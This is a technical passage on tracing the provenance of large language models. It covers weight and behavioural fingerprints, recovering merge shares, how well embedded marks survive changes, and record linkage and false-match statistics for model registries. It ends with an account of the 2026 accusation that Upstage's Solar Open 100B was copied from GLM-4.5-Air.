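A developer can make a model deeper by repeating some of its layers and training the result further. ModelDNA missed SOLAR-10.7B, which grew from 32 to 48 layers this way. This happened because ModelDNA's fingerprint compares layer 20 of one model with layer 20 of the other, and those layers no longer correspond after an expansion.

GhostSpec lines the layers up first. It calculates the distance D(i, j) between each layer i of the shallower model and each layer j of the deeper one, then looks for the cheapest way to pair them without changing their order. The lowest cost of pairing the first i layers, with layer i matched to layer j, is

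C(i, j) = D(i, j) + min [C(i − 1, k) + (j − k − 1)ρ], over all k < j

Here k is the layer matched to layer i − 1, and ρ is the penalty for each skipped layer. Suppose someone builds a 48-layer model by stacking layers 1 to 24 of a 32-layer model, followed by layers 9 to 32 of the same model. The algorithm can pair the first 24 layers with their originals, skip the next 16, and pair the last eight. The total penalty is then only 16ρ plus any differences introduced by later training.

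Wang and colleagues tested this on an 11-billion-weight expansion of Mistral 7B and got a score of 0.976. Plain cosine similarity also gave 0.90 for that pair, so even a crude comparison may detect an expanded model if the software runs one.

Liu and colleagues' method scored SOLAR itself at 0.574 against Mistral 7B, while REEF scored it at 0.32. Liu and colleagues' method scored models from different families no higher than 0.38, so 0.574 points to a connection. But two generations of Alibaba's Qwen scored 0.575 against each other, so the method alone can't show whether a developer expanded a model or built a new one in the same family.

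Developers can also replace each feed-forward network with several experts, as HonestAGI accused Huawei of doing with Qwen. Camelidae-8x7B is an openly documented conversion of Llama 2 7B. Its cosine similarity to Llama 2 was 0.02, but GhostSpec, which reads only the attention tables, gave 0.976. Wang and colleagues also applied GhostSpec to Huawei's Pangu. Among the models they compared, Pangu was most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tune of it, and had almost no similarity to Yi or Llama 2. This result supports HonestAGI's suspicion with a different measurement, but both measurements rely on the attention tables, and Wang and colleagues say that confirming a connection would take more evidence.

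### Merging, and how to split a merge

A merged model's fingerprint stays close to those of its parents when the parents share a base model. *AttnDiff* reports cosine similarities of about 0.999 between the Japanese model Evollm-jp-7b and each of its three parents. Scores like these identify the model family but not the specific parents, because another fine-tune of the same base would probably score about as high.

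Bin Adil and Aamir found a way to recover the parents' shares. Most merging methods make each new weight a fixed mixture of the parents' weights, at least approximately. Since modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, the merge's sample is the same mixture of the parents' samples. If y is the merge's list of sampled weights and x₁, x₂ and so on are the candidates' lists, the tool looks for the shares αᵢ that minimize

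|y − Σ αᵢxᵢ|², with Σ αᵢ = 1

This is least squares with one added condition, that the shares sum to one. Without the condition, Bin Adil and Aamir say, the results are noise. The candidates' lists are more than 99 percent similar because they all contain the same base model, and the base swamps the small differences that identify each parent. When the shares sum to one, every possible mixture contains the base exactly once. The tool can therefore subtract one candidate, x₀, from everything and fit only the differences:

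y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

Suppose a base model has the weights (10, 10, 10), parent A has (10, 11, 10) and parent B has (10, 10, 11). A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.997. A merge of 60% A and 40% B has the weights (10, 10.6, 10.4). Subtracting A from the merge leaves (0, −0.4, 0.4), and subtracting A from B leaves (0, −1, 1). The first difference is 0.4 times the second, so the merge is 40% B and 60% A.

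Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B's developer had combined three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, and assigned the base model a share of −0.01. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose recipe changes from layer to layer, the shares recovered from the attention tables had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

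The tool still wouldn't certify Monarch-7B as a merge. It requires a mixture to reduce the error left by the best single parent by at least 30 percent, because adding an irrelevant second parent to an ordinary fine-tune can reduce it by about 25 percent by chance. Monarch's mixture reduced it by only 22 percent. The model's developer had used a merging method that adds noise by randomly dropping some of the parents' changes. Two of the parents also differ from the base in nearly the same way, so the tool warned that it couldn't reliably estimate how much each contributed. The close agreement with the recipe may therefore be partly luck.

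The tool's answer also depends on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and the tool assigned Monarch-7B a share of 1.000 when that model was on the list. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the tool assigned one of them 0.44, although nobody had mixed it in at that proportion. The tool can't split merges that change the number of layers.

### Reordering and rotation

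Reordering or rotating a model's weights changes its answers only by tiny rounding differences, so tests that use only the answers, including tests for embedded marks, work as well as before.

Position-by-position comparisons fail when a model's parts are reordered. When Tang and colleagues reordered the attention units, the feed-forward units and the numbers passed between layers, the cosine similarity between Llama 3.1 8B and its own copy fell to 0.04. HuRef's terms still scored 1.000 and TrFP scored 0.997. GhostSpec gave reordered and rescaled copies of Llama 2 7B the same score, 0.976.

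### Distillation

A distilled student normally starts from its own random weights, and the teacher's weights affect its training only through the teacher's outputs. Shuffling the teacher's units would not change those outputs or the student that learned from them, so the student's weights can't resemble the teacher's particular arrangement except by chance. Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as invisible to any comparison of weights.

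A weight fingerprint identifies the model that supplied another model's starting weights, but not models that supplied only outputs for training. FuseLLM-7B's developers trained it on the combined output probabilities of Llama 2 7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT. *AttnDiff* gives its cosine similarity to Llama 2 as 0.9997, so it evidently started from Llama 2's weights. Its similarity to OpenLLaMA is 0.02 and to MPT 0.00. Many products that developers call distilled also start from one model's weights and train on another's answers.

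*AttnDiff* argues that its own activity measure also links FuseLLM to OpenLLaMA and MPT, with scores of about 0.79. That's weak evidence, because Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.75 for unrelated models using the same measure. Unrelated models scored below 0.23 in the *AttnDiff* experiments, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

### What happens to answer-based tests

Recognizing a known model from its answers is much easier than recognizing altered versions of it. LLMmap, a test by Pasquini and colleagues, identified the right model 95 percent of the time when the model was on its list. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tested LLMmap on a harder set of 149 versions of seven base models, including fine-tunes, merges, distilled models and models with different system prompts.

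The results are given as AUC, the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5. LLMmap scored 0.63, Gao and colleagues' two-sample test 0.66, and the best answer-based method 0.72. REEF, which needs access to the model's internals, scored 0.90. At thresholds that wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs as related, the five answer-based methods identified 23 to 37 percent of the related pairs, and REEF identified 63 percent.

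The best of the five, ZeroPrint, makes small changes to the wording of coding questions and measures how the answers shift. All the methods had a limit of 200 queries per model. Giving ZeroPrint 600 queries increased its AUC to 0.78, so some of the weakness comes from small samples. It did worse with general knowledge questions (AUC 0.62 to 0.68), because altered copies of a model complete code more consistently than they answer in ordinary prose.

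### How embedded marks hold up

Later training can erase an embedded mark because nothing in that training preserves it. *CTCC* (2025) and *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) tested several schemes on Llama 2 7B. Instructional Fingerprinting (IF) uses rare words as secret triggers, HashChain uses ordinary questions, and CTCC uses contradictions between two of the user's messages. EverTracer checks whether a model has memorized some private text. ProFlingo searches for strange prompts that make one particular model give a chosen wrong answer, without training a mark into the model. The table gives the percentage of marks or prompts that worked or, for EverTracer, the percentage of private texts it recognized.

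| Scheme | Unaltered model | 4-bit copy | Fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| HashChain | 90 | 90 | 0 | 70 |
| ProFlingo | 100 | 90 | 100 | 2 |
| CTCC | 100 | 100 | 41 | 65 |
| EverTracer | 98 | Not tested | 79 | 72 |

HashChain survived pruning but not fine-tuning, while ProFlingo did the opposite. An owner who tests a scheme against only one kind of change could easily pick one that fails under another.

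Results also vary between teams. In the *CTCC* tests, 4-bit quantization did not affect IF. Hong and colleagues tested IF on three other models, and none of the marks worked after 4-bit quantization. They also tested CTCC on Qwen3-8B, where it worked 62 percent of the time before any changes and never after fine-tuning. Designers tend to report good results for their own schemes, so tests by competitors are a useful check.

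Merging often damages marks more than fine-tuning does. If embedding a mark adds a change Δ to the weights, merging the model half and half with an unmarked one leaves only Δ/2, which may be too little to make the model give the secret reply. HashChain stopped working even when the marked model made up 80 percent of the merge. Nasery and colleagues' marks worked 88 percent of the time on Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning and more than 80 percent of the time afterward, but none survived merging in Hong and colleagues' tests. EverTracer, however, remained detectable when the marked model made up only 10 percent of the merge.

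Hong and colleagues' own scheme, which uses error correction, recovered the owner's name after every change they tried, but the code can repair at most eight wrong groups out of 24. If each answer survives with probability p and errors are scattered at random, a whole group of eight answers survives with probability p⁸. By this calculation, the scheme needs about 95 percent of its answers to survive. About five groups fail at p = 0.97, which the code can repair, but about 13 fail at p = 0.91, which is too many. This matches an experiment in which Hong and colleagues varied how strongly they embedded the mark and recovered the name when 96.9 percent of the answers were correct, but not at 90.6 percent.

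### Comparing the fingerprints

This table summarizes the results. "Internal activity" covers only measures, such as TrFP, that can also tell unrelated models apart, so it excludes REEF and AttnDiff.

| Change | Cosine of weights | Singular values or HuRef's terms | Internal activity | Answers | Embedded marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | Matches once aligned | Matches | Matches | Matches | Match |
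| 4-bit quantization | Matches if the tool can read the format | Usually matches | Matches | Usually matches | Depends on the scheme |
| Light fine-tuning | Matches | Matches | Matches | Unreliable | Depends on the scheme |
| Long continued training | Weaker but clear | Singular values match; HuRef's terms may fail | Matches | Unreliable | Little tested |
| Pruning individual weights | Matches | Matches | Matches | Unreliable | Depends on the scheme |
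| Structured pruning | Fails unless units are paired first | Singular values match; HuRef's terms are weak | Usually matches | Unreliable | Depends on the scheme |
| Added or removed layers | Needs layers aligned | Singular values match once aligned | Weaker | Little tested | Little tested |
| Merging | Matches the family, not the exact parents | Matches | Matches | Unreliable | Often lost |
| Reordering or rotation | Fails | Matches | Matches | Matches | Match |
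| Distillation into new weights | No trace | No trace | No reliable trace | May match, but doesn't prove copying | Unlikely to transfer |

### When the signals disagree

Deliberate evasion defeats many published fingerprinting schemes, including some that researchers had believed were robust. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore recommend combining signals that depend on different properties of a model, since evading all of them takes more work than evading one. Investigators who run prompts through a model can also hold some prompts back. In a small experiment, *AttnDiff* found that fresh prompts still gave a score of at least 0.988 for a model trained to avoid a match on other prompts.

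Disagreement between signals is a reason to look closer. If two models have a low cosine similarity but nearly identical singular values, someone may have rearranged the units of a copy, since fine-tuning normally leaves them in place. The cause may also be innocent, such as the row reordering in GGUF conversion. The investigator can pair up similar units and compare the weights again.

When the attention tables match but the feed-forward tables don't, the developer may have converted the model to a mixture of experts. Similar answers from models with unrelated weights suggest distillation or shared training data, so training records would be more useful than another weight comparison. If the weights match but the answers don't, the investigator should check the system prompt and settings before assuming further training changed the model's behavior.

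A combined score can hide these patterns. In modelDNA's probability, for example, low scores on the other three signals can outweigh strong agreement on singular values. An investigator should read the separate scores even when the tool reports no match.

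## Matching entries across registries and limiting false matches

A fingerprint can show whether two models are related, but a regulator searching for undeclared aliases doesn't know which two to compare. A registry with n entries has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 entries and about 4.2 trillion for the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face. Hospitals and statistical offices have the same problem when they look for one person's records in several databases. They use record linkage, which first compares details that are quick to check, then examines the pairs that look most alike more carefully.

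### Standardizing entries and choosing pairs

Two registries can record the same fact differently. One might give a model's size as "7B" and the other as 7.24 billion weights, or one might write a company's name in Chinese characters and the other in English. Before comparing entries, the registrar should convert sizes to plain numbers, put names into one script and drop endings such as "Ltd."

The most useful fields describe the model itself, such as its number of layers, its width (how many numbers pass from one layer to the next) and its tokenizer (the vocabulary and rules it uses to split text into tokens). Official registries rarely collect these, but anyone with the model's weight files can read the shapes of its weight tables from a header of a few kilobytes. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does this, and also hashes the tokenizer so that two tokenizers are easy to compare.

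The registrar can then compare only the pairs that agree on a chosen field, a step called blocking. Bin Adil and Aamir published a family tree of 55 models, which make 1,485 pairs. Only 475 of those pairs had compatible layer counts, so blocking on layer count removed about two-thirds of the comparisons.

Blocking also misses any real match whose entries differ on the chosen field. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) lists these missed matches among the method's main limitations. Blocking on layer count would miss expanded models such as SOLAR-10.7B. A second pass that blocks on width and tokenizer could recover them, because repeating layers doesn't change a model's width. Finding a model with a rebuilt vocabulary requires a pass that ignores the tokenizer. Several loose passes usually find more matches than a single strict one, but they also produce more pairs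 to check.

### Scoring a pair

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard scoring method in 1969. For each field, m is the probability that two entries agree if they are the same model, and u is the probability that they agree if they are unrelated. The field adds this many bits to the pair's score:

- log₂(m/u) if the entries agree
- log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) if they disagree

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds that two entries describe the same model. Suppose two entries have the same tokenizer, layer count and width but different developer names. The probabilities are assumed for illustration.

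| Observation | Probability if the same model | Probability if unrelated | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tokenizer | 0.9 | 0.05 | +4.17 |
| Same dimensions | 0.98 | 0.02 | +5.61 |
| Different developer name | 0.9 | 0.999 | −0.15 |

The last row is a disagreement, so its probabilities are 1 − m and 1 − u. The total is about 9.6 bits, which multiplies the odds of a match by about 795.

Even with that evidence, the pair is probably not a duplicate, because duplicates are rare. If the 1,000-entry registry contains 10 duplicate pairs, the odds that a randomly chosen pair is a duplicate are 10 to 499,490, or about 1 to 50,000. Multiplying by 795 raises them to about 1 to 63. About eight of the duplicate pairs would fit this description, along with about 500 unrelated pairs. Reaching even odds would take 15.6 bits of evidence.

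Different developer names lower the log-odds of a match by only 0.15 bits because nearly all unrelated pairs have them, and so do most undeclared aliases. A shared name would be much more informative, multiplying the odds by 0.1/0.001, or 100, under the same assumptions.

Agreement on a rare tokenizer is stronger evidence of a match than agreement on a common one. If 20 percent of all entries use a popular tokenizer, an unrelated model has a 20 percent chance of using it too, so agreement multiplies the odds of a match by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If 0.2 percent use an unusual tokenizer, agreement multiplies the odds by 450. With the other two fields unchanged, the odds are about 1 to 250 for the popular tokenizer and 2 to 5 for the unusual one.

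### When fields go together

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent among related pairs of models and also among unrelated pairs. Model fields often aren't independent, because a developer who adopts a published design may also adopt its tokenizer. Two unrelated models with the same dimensions are therefore more likely to share a tokenizer than other unrelated pairs are.

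Suppose half of the unrelated pairs with the same dimensions also share a tokenizer. The probability that an unrelated pair agrees on both is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, rather than 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The score falls from 9.6 bits to 6.3, and the odds fall from 1:63 to about 1:630. A registrar who added layer count, width, total weights and number of attention heads as four separate fields would inflate the score much more, since all four may come from one settings file. It is safer to combine such fields into one and measure how often unrelated pairs agree on all of them.

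Registrars can estimate u by drawing random pairs, because almost all of them are unrelated. They could estimate m from models with documented parents, but someone who wants to hide a copy may change exactly the fields that honest developers leave alone. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes two methods Fellegi and Sunter used to estimate both probabilities, both of which assume that fields are independent. According to *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes* (2020), Belin and Rubin found that the Fellegi-Sunter method misstates real error rates because fields usually aren't independent.

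The scores are still useful for ranking. Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs into links, non-links and possible links, and keeps the uncertain group as small as the chosen error rates allow. In a model registry, the possible links would then go through a fingerprint comparison. Even the highest score on these fields shouldn't be enough to link two entries, since independent reproductions such as OpenLLaMA would also score highly.

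### What scale does to error rates

For a registrar who has every model's files, computing power isn't the main obstacle to skipping the filtering and fingerprinting everything. At Bin Adil and Aamir's rate of two minutes per model, 1,000 models would take about 33 hours, and the fingerprints would fill only 1.5 gigabytes.

False matches are a bigger problem. Bin Adil and Aamir found no errors in 107 trials, but that result is compatible with a false match rate near 2.8 percent. Across all pairs in the registry, that rate would produce about 14,000 false matches, compared with 10 real duplicates. The true rate may be far lower, and Bin Adil and Aamir claim only "no errors at this scale".

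As a rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no errors, the error rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To show that a full comparison of this registry would produce fewer than one false match on average, a tester would need to check about 1.5 million unrelated pairs without an error. About 1,730 separately trained models would supply that many pairs. But each model would appear in 1,729 of them, so one unusual model could cause many errors at once, and the pairs would provide less evidence than 1.5 million independent trials.

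A single false match between two model families can also lead a registry to combine everything in them. If A matches B and B matches C, the registry might put all three under one number. The registrar should compare A with C directly before grouping them. A low score may mean that one of the links is false, or that B was made by merging models from two unrelated families.

### Correcting for many comparisons

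A p-value cutoff of 0.05 is common for a single comparison, but applying it to 499,500 unrelated pairs would give about 25,000 false matches. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of comparisons. This lowers the cutoff to 0.05/499,500, or about 1 in 10 million, and limits the chance of any false match in the registry to at most 5 percent.

Some tests cannot reach a p-value as small as 1 in 10 million. The exact test by Zhu and colleagues, which compares a model with shuffled copies of itself, would need about 10 million copies for each pair of models. Their shortcut can produce far smaller p-values. Their second version, for models with different architectures, gives only approximate p-values, and the 141 unrelated pairs they checked are far too few to show that a p-value of 1 in 10 million is reliable.

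Filtering pairs before testing makes the correction less strict. If only 508 pairs remain, the cutoff is about 1 in 10,000. This is valid with the exact test and its shortcut because their guarantee already holds for unrelated models of identical shape. However, running the fingerprint test on every pair, keeping the 508 highest scores and correcting for only those would be invalid.

Holm's version of the correction is slightly less strict. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/N, the second with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. With three p-values of 0.0001, 0.004 and 0.03, the cutoffs are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. The plain correction would have compared all three with 0.017, and 0.03 would have failed. In a large registry with only a few duplicates, the two versions are nearly identical, because dividing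 by 499,490 is almost the same as dividing by 499,500.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) applies Holm's correction to a test that needs only the models' answers. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect, its possible parents and unrelated control models, then counts how often the suspect's first token matches each other model's. If a control model matches most often, the test stops and reports no parent. Otherwise, it checks whether the leading candidate's match rate is significantly higher than every other model's.

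For example, suppose the suspect agrees with the leading candidate on 55 percent of 1,000 prompts and with the runner-up on 48 percent. Then

z = (0.55 − 0.48) / √(2 × 0.515 × 0.485 / 1,000) ≈ 3.1

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0009. With ten models to beat, Holm's strictest cutoff is 0.005, so the candidate passes easily.

On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the parents the test reported were correct, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of the real relationships. The correction can't remove all the remaining false matches, because it accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Nikolić and colleagues point out that two independently built medical models may really answer alike. More prompts would only make that resemblance more certain. The control models therefore have to include close competitors of the suspected parent, such as other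 medical models.

### Adding a second test

A second test with independent errors reduces false matches more than a slightly stricter cutoff on the first. If each test wrongly matches 2.8 percent of unrelated pairs, both tests wrongly match only about 0.08 percent (0.028²). The table shows the whole process applied to the 1,000-entry registry. It assumes that the first fingerprint test catches 95 percent of the real duplicates that reach it and the second catches 90 percent. In the last column, half of the unrelated pairs with the same dimensions share a tokenizer, as in the earlier example.

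| Pairs left after each step | Real duplicates | Unrelated pairs, if fields are independent | Unrelated pairs, if fields overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 10 | 499,490 | 499,490 |
| Same tokenizer and dimensions | 8.8 | 499 | 4,995 |
| First fingerprint test | 8.4 | 14 | 140 |
| Second fingerprint test | 7.5 | 0.4 | 4 |

The row for the first test shows how much the error rate depends on the way a registry calculates it. Fellegi and Sunter divide the false matches by all the unrelated pairs, so 14 false matches give a rate of 0.003 percent. Belin and Rubin preferred to divide by the reported matches, which gives more than 60 percent. A developer whose model is flagged can use only the second rate to estimate the chance that the flag is wrong.

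The 2.8 percent is an upper limit from a small test, so the real numbers may be lower. They may also be higher, because the filter selects pairs that resemble each other. A registrar should measure the false match rate on unrelated models with the same dimensions and tokenizer, since those are the pairs the fingerprint test will receive.

Independent tests are as hard to find as independent fields. Running the same fingerprint twice adds nothing if similar training recipes caused the first error. If 30 percent of the first test's false matches also pass the second, about four remain, rather than the 0.4 expected if the tests were independent. Two measures of the attention tables, such as their standard deviations and singular values, may well fail together. Pairing a weight comparison with a test of answers makes shared errors less likely, although answer tests miss many altered copies. *Training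 Leaves Traces* (2026) similarly recommends combining the scores from its weight-based method with metadata, release records and human review.

### Why registries can't simply exchange hashes

Two regulators may want to compare closed models whose developers don't let either regulator share the weights. Sharing full fingerprints is also risky. Zeng and colleagues warn that numbers such as HuRef's terms can reveal a model's size and the distribution of its weights.

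The regulators could exchange ordinary hashes of each table of weights, which would catch exact copies. Hashing fingerprints wouldn't catch fine-tuned copies, because a fine-tuned copy's fingerprint is slightly different from the original's, and that makes its hash completely different. Rounding the fingerprints before hashing them doesn't help much. If a fingerprint has 512 numbers and each has an independent 1 percent chance of rounding differently in the copy, all 512 match only 0.6 percent of the time (0.99⁵¹²).

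A similarity-preserving hash avoids this by giving similar fingerprints similar hashes. One common kind, SimHash, draws random planes through the space of fingerprints and records one bit for each plane, depending on which side of it the fingerprint lies. The hashes of two fingerprints at an angle θ differ in a fraction θ/180° of their bits. Fingerprints with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart, so their 512-bit hashes differ in about 74 bits. Unrelated fingerprints are close to perpendicular, so their hashes differ in about 256 bits.

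Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model by subtracting its average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, then averaging the result over the middle layers. Hashes of these fingerprints alone assigned all 76 derived models to the correct one of six base families. But when they compared a pruned relative of Llama 3.1 with other members of its family, its hashes scored only 0.08 to 0.16 against four of them, on a scale where unrelated models score about zero.

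Xu and Sheng suggest a similarity cutoff of 0.2, which would miss that pruned model. If unrelated fingerprints are exactly perpendicular, a 512-bit hash would falsely match about three unrelated pairs per million at this cutoff, or one or two pairs in the 1,000-entry registry. They tested only eight unrelated models, or 28 pairs, and haven't tested deliberate evasion. Reordering the numbers that pass between layers would also reorder the fingerprint, so a copy disguised this way would probably look unrelated.

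Researchers have tried similar hashes on image-recognition networks for several years. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) describes two early versions. A more recent version, from Yang and Chen's *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025), takes about a second to summarize the shape of a network's weight distribution in 484 bits. It counts two networks as a match if their weighted bit difference is below 0.32. Fine-tuned copies stayed below that limit, as did copies with fewer than 70 percent of their weights pruned. The eight original networks differed from one another by at least 0.35.

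That margin is thin, and because all eight networks have different architectures, the experiment doesn't show whether the hash can separate two independently trained networks with the same architecture. Distilled students with the teacher's architecture also matched their teachers. If those students started from fresh random weights, the hash was matching architecture or training style, and a registry that relied on it would accuse developers of copying weights they had never seen.

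### Comparing in secret

Private set intersection is a cryptographic procedure that lets two parties find the items on both their lists while keeping the rest secret. Standard versions find only exact matches, so two registries could use them to compare tensor hashes. To compare noisy fingerprints, the registries could cut each 512-bit SimHash into 32 pieces of 16 bits and look for pairs that share at least one piece in the same position. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, each piece matches with probability 0.856¹⁶, or about 8 percent, so at least one of the 32 matches about 94 percent of the time. For unrelated models, the chance of at least one match is about 1 in 2,000. Two registries with 1,000 entries each would get about 490 chance matches from a million pairs, few enough to check.

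*Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct solution. Its procedure first gives nearby items on the two lists the same secret label, then checks the distance between items whose labels match. The work required grows in proportion to the length of the lists, and the procedure runs 9 to 145 times as fast as two recent alternatives. It can use ordinary geometric distance, which would suit fingerprints scaled to length 1, because the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them.

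The procedure requires each item to differ clearly from every other item on its own list in at least one of its numbers, a condition that model registries would often fail to meet. Ten fine-tunes of Llama in one registry might have nearly identical fingerprints, so the registrar would first have to group them and submit one representative. The security proof also assumes that both registries follow the procedure honestly. Yang and colleagues intend the procedure for uses such as face and fingerprint recognition, and how well it would handle AI models is an open question.

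The secure sketch is another tool from biometrics. *Fuzzy Extractors* uses it to build what the paper calls a fuzzy extractor, which turns noisy data into keys.

 

A registry with a fingerprint w publishes a short sketch s and an ordinary hash of w. Anyone who holds a similar enough fingerprint can combine it with s to recover w exactly, then check the result against the hash. An unrelated fingerprint produces a different value, whose hash doesn't match.

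*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025), a paper on face recognition, explains that most secure sketches use an error-correcting code. For example, a code might have only two valid words, 000 and 111, and a model might have the fingerprint w = 101. The registry picks a valid word at random, say 111, and publishes s = 010, which marks the bits where that word differs from w. A second registry has a similar model with the fingerprint 100. It flips the bits marked in s to get 110, corrects this to the nearest valid word, 111, and flips the same bits again to recover w = 101.

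The sketch always reveals part of the fingerprint, and it reveals more as the tolerance rises. To tolerate differences in 14 percent of 512 bits, it must reveal at least 300 bits of information. For merges with a cosine similarity near 0.7, the minimum is about 420 bits, which leaves fewer than 100 secret. There doesn't seem to be a published trial of secure sketches on AI models.

Zeng and colleagues describe a narrower option for comparing a closed model with a public one. The closed model's owner calculates the cosine similarity of the two models' HuRef terms and publishes it with a zero-knowledge proof that the calculation is correct. This could show whether a closed product derives from Llama, but it doesn't cover comparisons between two closed models.

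The simplest arrangement is a trusted comparer that receives everyone's fingerprints and reports only the matches. Xu and Sheng propose one for disputes, but they haven't built it, and they warn that it would be a single point of failure. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool already does much the same for public models, using a 57-megabyte database that contains no full weights. A comparer for closed models would also need to calculate the fingerprints itself or require proof that they are correct.

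### Matching companies and owners

Registries also need to recognize the same company under different names. Comparing spellings often isn't enough, since it wouldn't link "Shanghai Xiyu Technology" to MiniMax or "Anysphere" to Cursor. A list of trade names helps, and New York will require large frontier developers to file one.

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is more dependable. It is a 20-character code assigned to a single legal entity, and its last two characters are check digits for catching typing errors. Banks and securities regulators use LEIs to identify the parties to financial trades. The public LEI database lists each company's official name and address and, in many cases, its direct and ultimate parent companies. If three subsidiaries in different countries register models, a registrar can look up their LEIs and may find that they share a parent.

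The database has gaps because many small companies have no LEI, some let theirs lapse, and a company can decline to name its parent for certain permitted reasons. A "parent" must also be a company that includes the subsidiary in its consolidated accounts, so an individual founder who owns three developers wouldn't be listed as their parent. New York's disclosure statements could fill part of that gap, because privately held developers must list everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent. Under the New York State Senate's text, the oversight office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact persons, but the text doesn't specify whether the list will include owners. The office could also ask developers for an LEI.

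Ownership can enter the score like any other field. Suppose 30 percent of duplicate pairs have a common owner, compared with 0.5 percent of unrelated pairs. Finding a common owner then multiplies the odds that a pair is a duplicate by 60, so the earlier odds of 1 to 63 would become almost even. Finding no common owner multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.995, or about 0.7, which changes them only slightly.

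The factor of 60 is probably too high for companies in the same corporate group, because they often use the same tokenizers and designs in models they trained separately. Shared investors can also mislead, because a fund that owns 5 percent of a dozen developers would link all of them in New York's records, even if none has had access to another's weights. Registrars should therefore score a controlling owner separately from a minority investor, and use either one only to decide which models to compare.

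## From a match to a finding

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the South Korean startup Sionic AI, accused Upstage of passing off a Chinese model as its own. Upstage was one of the five teams in the government's competition to build domestic models, and two days earlier it had released its entry, Solar Open 100B. Ko had compared some of its weights with those of GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and found them almost identical. He apologized on 3 January. The similarity was real, but he hadn't checked how similar unrelated models are.

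### The accusation against Upstage

Ko had compared the two models' normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through a model at a steady size. Each layer divides every number xᵢ in a list by the list's typical size s and multiplies it by a learned weight gᵢ, giving gᵢxᵢ/s. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* puts the similarity at 96.8 percent in certain sections. Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) gives a cosine similarity of 0.989 and reports that Ko expected only about 0.38 from independent models of similar design. Ko concluded that Upstage had taken these layers from GLM and retrained the rest.

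Reddit users had already claimed that Upstage's published code was GLM's with the names changed. They also found code for removing a component that GLM models use to predict several tokens at once. This made the accusation more plausible, but the code that runs a model is weak evidence of where its weights came from.

According to ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'*, some observers urged caution from the first day because Ko hadn't seen Upstage's training logs, data or internal code. His baseline was also a problem. He had found that matching layers of Solar and GLM were more alike than different layers within one model. But layers at different depths have different functions, so that comparison didn't show how alike the matching layers of two unrelated models would be.

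Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, denied the claim within two hours and invited Ko and other experts to a public session the next afternoon. About 70 people from industry and government attended and around 2,000 watched online, according to Digital Today. Kim showed them saved checkpoints and logs from Weights & Biases, an outside service that stores records of training runs. In the logs, the model's error started high and fell as it trained on more text.

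A start from random weights is easy to recognize in a training log. Solar's vocabulary has 196,000 tokens, and a model with random weights gives them all roughly equal probability, so its initial loss should be close to ln(196,000), or about 12.2. A copy of a trained model would normally start much lower. Rerunning a few stretches of training between saved checkpoints would have been stronger evidence than the log, because a developer can forge a loss curve.

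Kim also showed that Ko's measure gave scores of about 99 percent in comparisons with Meta's Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. If unrelated models score that high, a score of 96.8 or 98.9 percent is not evidence of copying.

Two of Kim's other arguments were weaker. The disputed weights make up about 0.0004 percent of Solar, or some 400,000 numbers, and he took this to mean that the other 99.9996 percent was completely different. But the size of the disputed part can't show whether Upstage copied the rest, and a small component can make a good fingerprint if fine-tuning doesn't change it. Kim also noted that Solar shares only about 80,000 vocabulary items with GLM, or 41 percent of Solar's vocabulary, whereas related models usually share more than 70 percent. But the same overlap is 53 percent of GLM's roughly 150,000 items, and a developer can rebuild a copied model's vocabulary anyway.

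In his apology, Ko explained that he had gone public before cross-checking his results because the model was a matter of national importance. Upstage had corrected the license notice on its code only after the dispute began, and the competition's evaluators faulted it for not mentioning open-source references, according to 박 (2026), in *1차 평가 네이버 탈락 '이변'…2차선 '독자성' 더 따진다*. Upstage still passed the first evaluation. *래블업, 업스테이지 '솔라' 규모 확대 뒷받침* (김, 2026) reports that by late October it was in the third round and the number of servers for developing Solar had doubled to 120.

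### Why unrelated models scored 99 percent

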